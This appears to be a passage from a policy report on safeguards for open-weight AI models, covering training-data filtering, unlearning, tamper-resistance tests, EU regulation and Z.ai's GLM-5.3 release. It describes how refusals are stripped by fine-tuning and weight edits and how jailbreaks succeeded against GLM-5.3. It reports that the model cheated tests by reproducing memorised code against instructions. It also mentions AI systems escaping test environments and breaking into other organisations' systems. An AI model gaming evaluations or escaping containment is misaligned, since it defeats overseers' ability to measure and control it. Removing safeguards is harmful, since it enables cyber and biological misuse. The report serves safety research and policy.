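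In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers still use evaluation practices designed mostly for closed models, and propose "proportional evaluation" to account for the additional risks of open weights. Only one family met all four criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Tse and colleagues have since called for worst-case testing before open release as well, and one of the two organizations behind their framework is Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models.

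OpenAI's version of the test would be too expensive for many developers. A volunteer group like EleutherAI cannot spend a million dollars attacking its own model, and the test would be a waste of money for a small model that performs far below existing ones. A cheaper first round could check whether removing refusals brings the model close to a dangerous level, and only models that come close would go through the expensive training. Large companies such as Alibaba would still have little excuse for not testing their models.

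The AI Act would probably not have required OpenAI to run these tests, even though the duties for general-purpose models had begun three days before the release. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Each can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, which gives an upper estimate of:

*2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP*

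Real training runs use well under the maximum speed. Unless OpenAI used a lot of additional compute to generate training data, the model was below the 10^25 threshold, and only a designation by the Commission could have made adversarial testing compulsory.

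## Deep Ignorance: building safeguards into the training data

OpenAI measured how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. A developer can also try to make the attacker's work harder. Refusals do little to help, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train them away, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn what was in them. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

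### A filter in two stages

Training data for a language model contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for a capable model to read one by one at a reasonable price. The researchers therefore combined a crude search with a more careful check:

1. They took thousands of scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from them that rarely appear in ordinary text.
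2. A program searched every document for these terms. Documents containing fewer than two went straight into the training data, as about 92 per cent did.
3. A small classifier called ModernBERT read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter dropped those above a set threshold.

The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled ones were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers also used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms.

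The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The standard filter dropped any document that the classifier rated as having at least a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous. A 50 per cent threshold would have removed less than 1 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The broadest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those documents. Much of that was probably harmless, since the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the final phase, even at its strict setting.

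Building and running the two-stage filter took about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, which added 0.83 per cent to the 3.1 × 10^22 used to train one model. About 70 per cent of the filter's operations went into preparing the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. The computation needed to run the filter depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with the size of the model. Filtering would therefore make up a much smaller share of the total for a model ten times larger trained on the same text.

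### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models from scratch with and without the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, though the filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach that total. Any difference between them should therefore come mainly from the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as laboratory techniques with both medical and military uses. The test is therefore a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model that can't answer any of the questions probably lacks that knowledge too, but a high score doesn't prove that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

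The test is also flawed, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, when guessing should give 25. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, in which the model is never shown the options together and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each one.

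| Training data | Hazard proxy, multiple choice | Hazard proxy, harder version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

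The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version, but they still scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version. This could mean that some knowledge got past the filter or that the models could still spot a likely answer.

Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. The largest loss on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that include some biology, was under two points. Two of the filtered models had a clearly higher average score than the unfiltered one, but most of that gain came from a single reading comprehension test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. All the models had modest abilities. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not turn any of the models into chat assistants.

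### How long the ignorance lasted

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs a batch of text through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps, and many within a few dozen.

The researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the expert-selected papers, the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. The best safeguards that developers add after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

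One of those was circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Before any tampering, it did slightly better on the multiple-choice test than filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. A business that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

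In a statement from the University of Oxford, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This goes further than the study, in which the attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the attack cost around $200. The researchers write that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

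O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder thing to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, but that included chemistry and cybersecurity, so the biology papers alone must have cost less. They suggest that a dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

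This resistance also affects legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory that wants to train a filtered model in virology will find it about as hard as an attacker would, although it can include virology documents in the prompt instead.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

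Models with circuit breaking often failed these questions even when the answer was in the text, so the two methods complement each other. The combination also resisted several other attacks better. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the documents.

It is hard to say how much this limit matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. But a novice may not understand it, and language models are especially good at explaining difficult texts. Casper and colleagues add that experts search better than novices, so a model with no knowledge of a field may also search it badly. They knew of no one who had tested this in a large model.

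The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by having Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the altered papers into the last phase of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and the filtered models' scores on the hazard test often rose, perhaps because the models still learned from the fake papers what biology answers tend to look like.

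### Repairing a finished model

Developers can filter training data only before they train a model, but they can apply unlearning afterwards. They collect hazardous texts and adjust the weights until the model's internal representation of those texts resembles random noise, while trying to leave its handling of other text unchanged. The model then answers hazardous questions badly, but the knowledge may still be recoverable.

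Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last. Their method, TAR, first applies ordinary unlearning and then rehearses attacks. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, checks how much ability has returned, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimizes:

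*a × (hazardous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to other abilities)*

For biology, the researchers set *a* to 4 and *b* to 1, and ran 750 rounds. Unlike unlearning, which is meant to change what the model can do now, TAR is meant to change the results of further training.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting model in 26 ways. The table shows biology scores, and guessing would again score 25 per cent. RMU is a widely used unlearning method.

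| Safeguard | Hazard proxy before attack | Hazard proxy after attack, on average | Other knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU hid the knowledge with almost no harm to the model's other abilities, but most of the knowledge came back after tampering. TAR resisted tampering much better but made the model considerably worse at other tasks. The average loss across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was 10.6 percentage points, which few companies would accept in a product. TAR also did little to make the model refuse harmful requests, and after tampering it still complied with more than 60 per cent of them.

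### Why claims of durability tend to shrink

Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the attack on RepNoise with the original model, settings and code, but put the training examples in different random orders, whereas the original test had kept the order fixed. This change alone was enough to make the defence fail. Small differences in the software, the settings or the format of the test questions could also change the results drastically.

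They found that models often kept knowledge they had supposedly unlearned, in forms that were easy to recover, and that a low WMDP score did not always mean the knowledge was gone. The second finding also applies to Deep Ignorance, which used the same benchmark, though with reworked questions.

An early version of the TAR paper, quoted by Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims hundreds. In their 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defence survives thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attack it, the best defences last several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the people who built the filter, including Casper and O'Brien, the survey's first two authors. However, they have published their models, so anyone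 can repeat the attack.

Two newer projects try to improve the tests. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) re-evaluates six defences and tracks how harmful and how capable a model becomes as the attacker keeps training it, because a defence that looks sound at one stopping point may fail soon after. *TamperTest* proposes a common framework that also follows the whole attack and summarises it in a single score for comparing models.

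Qi and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of claim, modeled on the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, but it is still useful to buyers. A comparable rating for a model would state which kind of tampering the safeguard survived, for how long and with what data.

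### Filtering larger models

The filtering study left open whether the method works for models much larger than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They removed individual words and word fragments rather than whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute.

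Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few hazardous documents that the filter misses might be enough to teach them dangerous knowledge. Filters also have to work across many languages and with images, and a developer may discover only at the end of an expensive training run that a filter has failed.

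Developers may also become less willing to discard data. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can learn something useful even from very poor text, so filters that help small models may hold back large ones. They studied filters for quality rather than safety, and removing a few per cent of the data is a small loss. But companies that are running short of text will want better evidence before they remove harmless biology along with dangerous material.

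### Modules that a developer can leave out

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge, so a developer that wanted to give virologists a fuller version would have to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by giving each sensitive subject its own small part of the network. The paper was written by a team from the company AE Studio and three others who work at Anthropic or as independent researchers.

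During training, each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules. Ordinary text trains the core. Text about virology always trains the virology module, and about half the time it also trains the core. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mostly in its module, though some reaches the core. To remove that knowledge, the developer deletes the module.

The researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the gap between models with and without the sensitive data widened as the models got larger. The method also took one training run instead of the five that filtering would have needed. But the tampering test used only about half a million tokens, while the attack in the filtering study used roughly 600 times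 as many. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines knowledge to designated weights. It works better than filtering when some hazardous texts are mislabelled, but it makes training less efficient. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models by moving hazardous knowledge into a few experts. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 80.8 per cent on the biology proxy with those experts and 32.4 per cent without them.

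The developer of an open-weight model would have to publish it without the module, because anyone who has the file could switch a disabled module back on. The developer would then offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service.

### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best against specific knowledge found in a small, recognizable part of the training data. Dangerous biology fits this description fairly well, because a model can't easily work out the results of laboratory experiments from novels and news reports.

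Filtering training data works less well against general tendencies, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One possible explanation is that a model has to recognize harmful behaviour to avoid it. Being rude also takes no special knowledge that filtering could remove.

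According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole scientific fields has also produced more durable results than filtering out niche topics, but developers would rather lose a narrow topic than a field. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data had little visible effect, and the survey suggests that whether a filter works may depend on its details. Outsiders can't tell which details were at fault, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

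Programming is the hardest case because the skill that lets a model find and repair software flaws also lets it find flaws to exploit, and the model learns that skill from the large amount of ordinary code that makes it useful. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem inside the network, where harmless and hazardous requests share so much vocabulary and structure that a model processes them similarly until its later layers. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, or delete a cybersecurity module like the one Roland and colleagues built from research papers. The model would then know fewer techniques, but it could still read code, and a strong model might work out many of the missing techniques on its own.

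### What a regulator could require now

No regulator can sensibly demand a safeguard that nobody can remove, because no such safeguard exists. A fixed number of fine-tuning steps would be a poor legal standard as well, since the same number means different things for different models and data. But the Code of Practice already gives the Commission a basis for asking about tamper resistance and data filtering. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, the Commission could reasonably ask the provider to:

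- state which hazardous knowledge it filtered out, by what method, and how much data this removed;
- train a pair of small models, with and without the filter, to show that the filter works;
- let an outside team attack the finished model with a stated budget, and report how its abilities changed throughout the attack;
- repeat the hazard tests with relevant documents and search tools available.

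The small models are needed because a company will not train its largest model twice. Testing on them would show if the filter had no effect, but would not prove that the filter works equally well at full size.

Such requests would go beyond current practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that in 2025 several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, adult content and personal data, and leaves filtering for specific harms to future work.

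Companies can't easily cite cost as a reason not to filter their training data, since EleutherAI developed its filter on donated processors and has published the code. They would still have to pay experts to define the hazardous material for each new field, which may cost more than the computing.

Timing is more difficult, because a developer has to filter the data before training begins, but the Commission may not hear of the model until training is under way. If the Commission first asks for filtering then, the provider has to restart training to comply fully. A filtering requirement therefore has to be in place early, at least for biology, where the danger is specific and a workable method exists. No comparable filter exists for hacking ability, so a regulator has to rely on worst-case tests before release and limits on who gets access first.

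## GLM-5.3: a model with strong cyber capabilities released after a two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that was unusually good at hacking. There was no proven way to filter hacking ability out of the training data, so the company held the weights back for two weeks of safety work and gave selected partners access in the meantime.

### From announcement to download

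Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had kept the base model of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used to investigate the July intrusion, and trained it further on long programming tasks. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during this training. The largest gains were in exploitation, or turning a software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai made these gains without repeating pre-training, which accounts for much of the compute that the AI Act's threshold measures.

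Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it tested and strengthened its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Wagner had a connection to Z.ai, since Concordia AI later wrote a framework for release decisions with the company.

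Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives the date as 25 August. Hugging Face's repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai created the repository on the 25th and may have opened it to the public later, which probably explains the difference. Anyone could download the files without approval, and the record lists about 442,000 downloads. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out at about the same time and was more popular at first.

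### What the two weeks changed

Little is publicly known about what Z.ai did during the delay. The company said it carried out a comprehensive safety evaluation, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. The model card has a long table of benchmark scores but no results from that evaluation. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

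When it announced the model, Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the downloaded file. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It can enforce that restriction on its own service, but not on a copy that someone else runs. Z.ai could have removed those functions from the published version, but later tests found strong hacking abilities in it.

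The delay may have helped defenders more. IlSoftware.it reports Z.ai's claim that a search of real code found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The company also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model. The figures do not show how many of the vulnerabilities had been fixed by 28 August. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and two weeks is not long for them to check a report, write a fix and get users to install it.

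Two weeks is also short for outside testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own after 32 days. The reviewers of gpt-oss asked only for changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, which is still longer than Z.ai's whole delay.

Compared with other Chinese developers, though, Z.ai was fairly open about the danger. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Z.ai, had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine had results published by launch. The developers may have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

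### The licence

The licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the permissive MIT licence, according to noze. People may use, change, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. However, a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it offers others access to models as a service and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without this condition.

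The clause applies to the large cloud companies, which already have security teams and can monitor their customers, but not to a small host that monitors nobody or a criminal with a rented server. The clause may give Z.ai some influence over how its largest competitors sell the model, but it does little to prevent misuse. It would also probably disqualify the larger model from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

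Hardware is a more effective restriction. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters and takes up roughly 1,500 gigabytes at full precision. KIberblick notes that even the most compressed version, which loses considerable quality, needs 217 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop can't run that version, but a company with its own servers can, as can anyone able to rent them.

### Z.ai's own figures

The table shows scores from the model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test how far it can get in turning flaws into attacks.

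| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

The sources disagree about which Anthropic model the last column describes. The card lists it as Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen call it Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations.

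Z.ai drew attention to GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym, which is 0.7 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran each task only once, so a difference that small could easily be chance. On the exploitation tests, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Anthropic's model but far ahead of its own predecessor.

Kimi K3 is the more useful comparison for judging marginal risk, because it was also an open-weight model. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored only a few points higher than Kimi K3 at finding flaws but much higher at exploiting them, with 54.4 against 32.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured Kimi K3 at 32 per cent, almost exactly the figure on Z.ai's card, which is some reason to trust how Z.ai ran the test.

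Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for how fast each model generates text, so "two hours" does not mean two hours of actual time. As noze points out, Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one other Chinese model as models it tested itself on ExploitGym. The scores for the American models presumably come from elsewhere.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it considered that ability too dangerous for wider access.

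*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). Chance could again explain the difference. These figures are much lower than Z.ai's reported score of 54.4 because that score gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only finished attacks.

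GLM-5.3 therefore failed in nearly nine out of ten attempts. So many failures would seriously hamper someone attacking a live system, but someone working on a private copy of the software can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none.

Anthropic also had researchers use the model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, in isolated test environments. GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser within a day and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's time. In another case, the smaller Flash model built an attack from flaws that were already public, which took eight hours of computing, cost $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. These are individual demonstrations by experts, so they show what is possible rather than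 how often a beginner would succeed.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a stake in the debate over open weights. It did not sign the July letter supporting them, and it used this study to repeat its call for governments to test all sufficiently capable models. It also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April rather than with Mythos 5, which makes the Chinese model look closer to the frontier than Z.ai's own table does. But a company that wants to sell closed models gains little commercially by announcing that a free model nearly matches one it had restricted.

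Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. If they were right, matching Mythos Preview is less alarming than Anthropic suggests.

Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. Kumari reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the leading American models. Because this estimate puts a Chinese model behind American ones, it seems unlikely that CAISI was exaggerating the threat, even though it belongs to a government competing with China.

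The security company Irregular tested the published model on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular's findings also give reason for caution about some of the scores. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so this may not change the models' ranking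 much, but it does make them look better at discovering unfamiliar flaws than they are. Z.ai limited internet access during its tests to prevent cheating, but this does not remove what a model has memorized.

### How well the safeguards held

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, and it refused a plainly malicious request in Anthropic's tests. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's testers met no refusals, perhaps because their tasks were less obviously criminal.

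Anthropic also modified the weights to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 per cent on one and 2 per cent on the other. The model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Within days of the release, other people had published their own modified versions. Other models are modified this way too, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for such versions.

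Nobody can alter Claude's weights this way because Anthropic does not publish them, so this part of the comparison mostly reflects the difference between open and closed models. The attacks that did not change the weights are a fairer test of what Z.ai built. They suggest that the company could have trained the model to refuse more reliably, but that two weeks were not enough to do so. More reliable refusals would have stopped casual users, but not someone willing to download a modified copy.

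Z.ai therefore seems to have spent at least part of the delay on refusals, the safeguard least likely to last after release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals in a test to find out what an attacker could get from it. Z.ai's model card includes no comparable test for GLM-5.3, and the public learned what an attacker could get from that model through a competitor, a month after the release.

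### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organizations have found that open models trail closed ones, and GLM-5.3 fits this pattern. In July 2026, shortly before GLM-5.3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
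| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and leading American models on cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Dates of release | Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3's weights in August | 4–5 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, given that they measure different things. Irregular's results suggest a longer gap for complicated attacks. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

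These figures all compare capabilities and don't account for access, which matters a great deal for marginal risk. Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. The four-month gap does not apply to people who could not pass the vetting, because the companies did not intend to give them access. For them, GLM-5.3 may have been the best hacking model available on the day it came out. KIberblick doubts that the release helped attackers that much, since anyone who can afford the hardware can also afford a $20 subscription to a closed model. But the article concedes that a model run on one's own machine has no provider to block it.

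### How much time a rule can buy

The gap sets a limit on what a law about open weights can achieve. Suppose a government requires a developer to withhold a model for some time after it is ready. The public gains the shorter of two periods:

*time gained = min(length of the delay, time until someone outside the rule publishes an equally capable model)*

If a law had made Z.ai wait six months to release GLM-5.3, and a developer the law did not reach had published a similar model after two, the law would have delayed access to these capabilities by only two months. For the other four, Z.ai's users would have gone without the model and nobody would have been safer. Several Chinese developers are close behind one another, so any rule that binds only some of them is likely to gain little time.

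A short gap between closed and open models also leaves little time to write a rule. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a model with similar results on ExploitBench. The AI Act took about three years to pass. A legislature that waits until a closed model shows a dangerous ability will still be debating when the open version appears. To use the months in between, it needs tests, thresholds and legal powers in place beforehand.

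Those months can still help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each flaw that developers fix before attackers get a comparable model is one fewer to exploit. A delay helps most if defenders can use the model during it and have enough people to fix what they find. Z.ai's two-week delay followed the same idea on a much smaller scale.

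### What defenders gain

Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion, which closed models had refused to help with, remains the best example of defensive use. According to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew on this case to warn that organizations without a tested open-weight model in reserve may be unable to investigate an attack while it is happening. KIberblick mentions a similar case from August, in which the maintainer of an open-source project could not get a commercial model to analyse a flaw in his own software.

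Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, so its case supports having a good open model available rather than releasing GLM-5.3 in particular. GLM-5.3 mainly adds the ability to exploit flaws, which is also of some use to defenders. Security researchers routinely build working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious and to decide what to fix first. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. Anthropic's own study gives this argument some support. Its researchers found browser flaws with GLM-5.3 and reported them to the browser's maintainers, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

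The main issue is who can act faster on a newly discovered flaw. An attacker can use it the same day, while a defender has to repair it and persuade users to update, and some hospital or factory equipment goes years without an update. Defenders' one advantage is that they can examine their own code before releasing it, which helps large software companies more than organizations running old systems. A hosted service with vetted access would give defenders much of the same benefit if it accepted small teams and did not refuse requests in an emergency.

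### The European response

European authorities have responded mainly by testing. Besides the Joint Research Centre's evaluation of Chinese open-weight models, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is experimenting with several of them. LB.ua, citing Politico, reports that ENISA also has access to leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it can compare them with the open-weight ones. Under the EU's action plan on AI and cybersecurity, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to build a shared platform for testing AI. The Commission drew up the plan after a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems.

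The officials did not name the Chinese models, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 is among them. The Joint Research Centre's study also includes American and European models and covers performance, limits and risks. The centre relies on published weights, so it can test a model only after anyone can download it. The results could serve as a warning to software companies and help officials assess the next model, but they come too late to influence the release of the model tested.

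European companies are adopting Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia replaced OpenAI's models with Mistral's in May, then dropped Mistral for open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. Ecosia said the change roughly halved its costs and improved quality. Its chief executive said Mistral's models were a year behind the competition.

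Chinese open models are attractive partly because they reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. In the summer, the US government briefly suspended foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reports that Jürgen Seitz, a German professor, then argued that Europe should run Chinese open models on European servers while it develops its own. No foreign government can switch off a downloaded model. The model may still carry political bias from its training, and Lingua Sinica cites research in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this bias. A European rule against such models would take away a fallback that European companies have begun to rely on, and criminals could still download the weights.

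### Evidence of misuse

No public report has linked GLM-5.3 to a real attack. Anthropic and Irregular both tested the model in isolated or simulated environments, and neither account mentions a victim. According to Lingua Sinica, researchers had described even GLM-5.2 as good enough for offensive use, but that is also a judgement about capability rather than a report of an attack.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has misused the model. Investigators could identify the language model behind the LameHug malware because the malware contacted it through a hosted service. If someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own server to find a flaw and then writes an ordinary attack, the victim's computer may contain no trace of a language model, and Z.ai would not see the activity. Serious attacks can also take months to discover, and the weights had been public for only two months when Irregular's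 results appeared.

Hundreds of thousands of downloads did not lead to a visible wave of attacks that investigators could trace to GLM-5.3, which counts against the most immediate fears. That may be because skilled attackers already had good tools, because unskilled ones still find the work too difficult, or because the attacks have gone unnoticed. Hosting companies could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how often customers try to use the model for attacks, though their figures would leave out everyone who runs it privately.

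## The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: deciding release by tested risk

Z.AI published no test results that could justify releasing GLM-5.3 when it did. In November 2026, the company and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a general method for making release decisions. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what other people could do with a model after modifying it, and then publish the weights, restrict access for a time, or hold the model back. They do not want to ban open weights or to exempt them from safety duties because of their licence.

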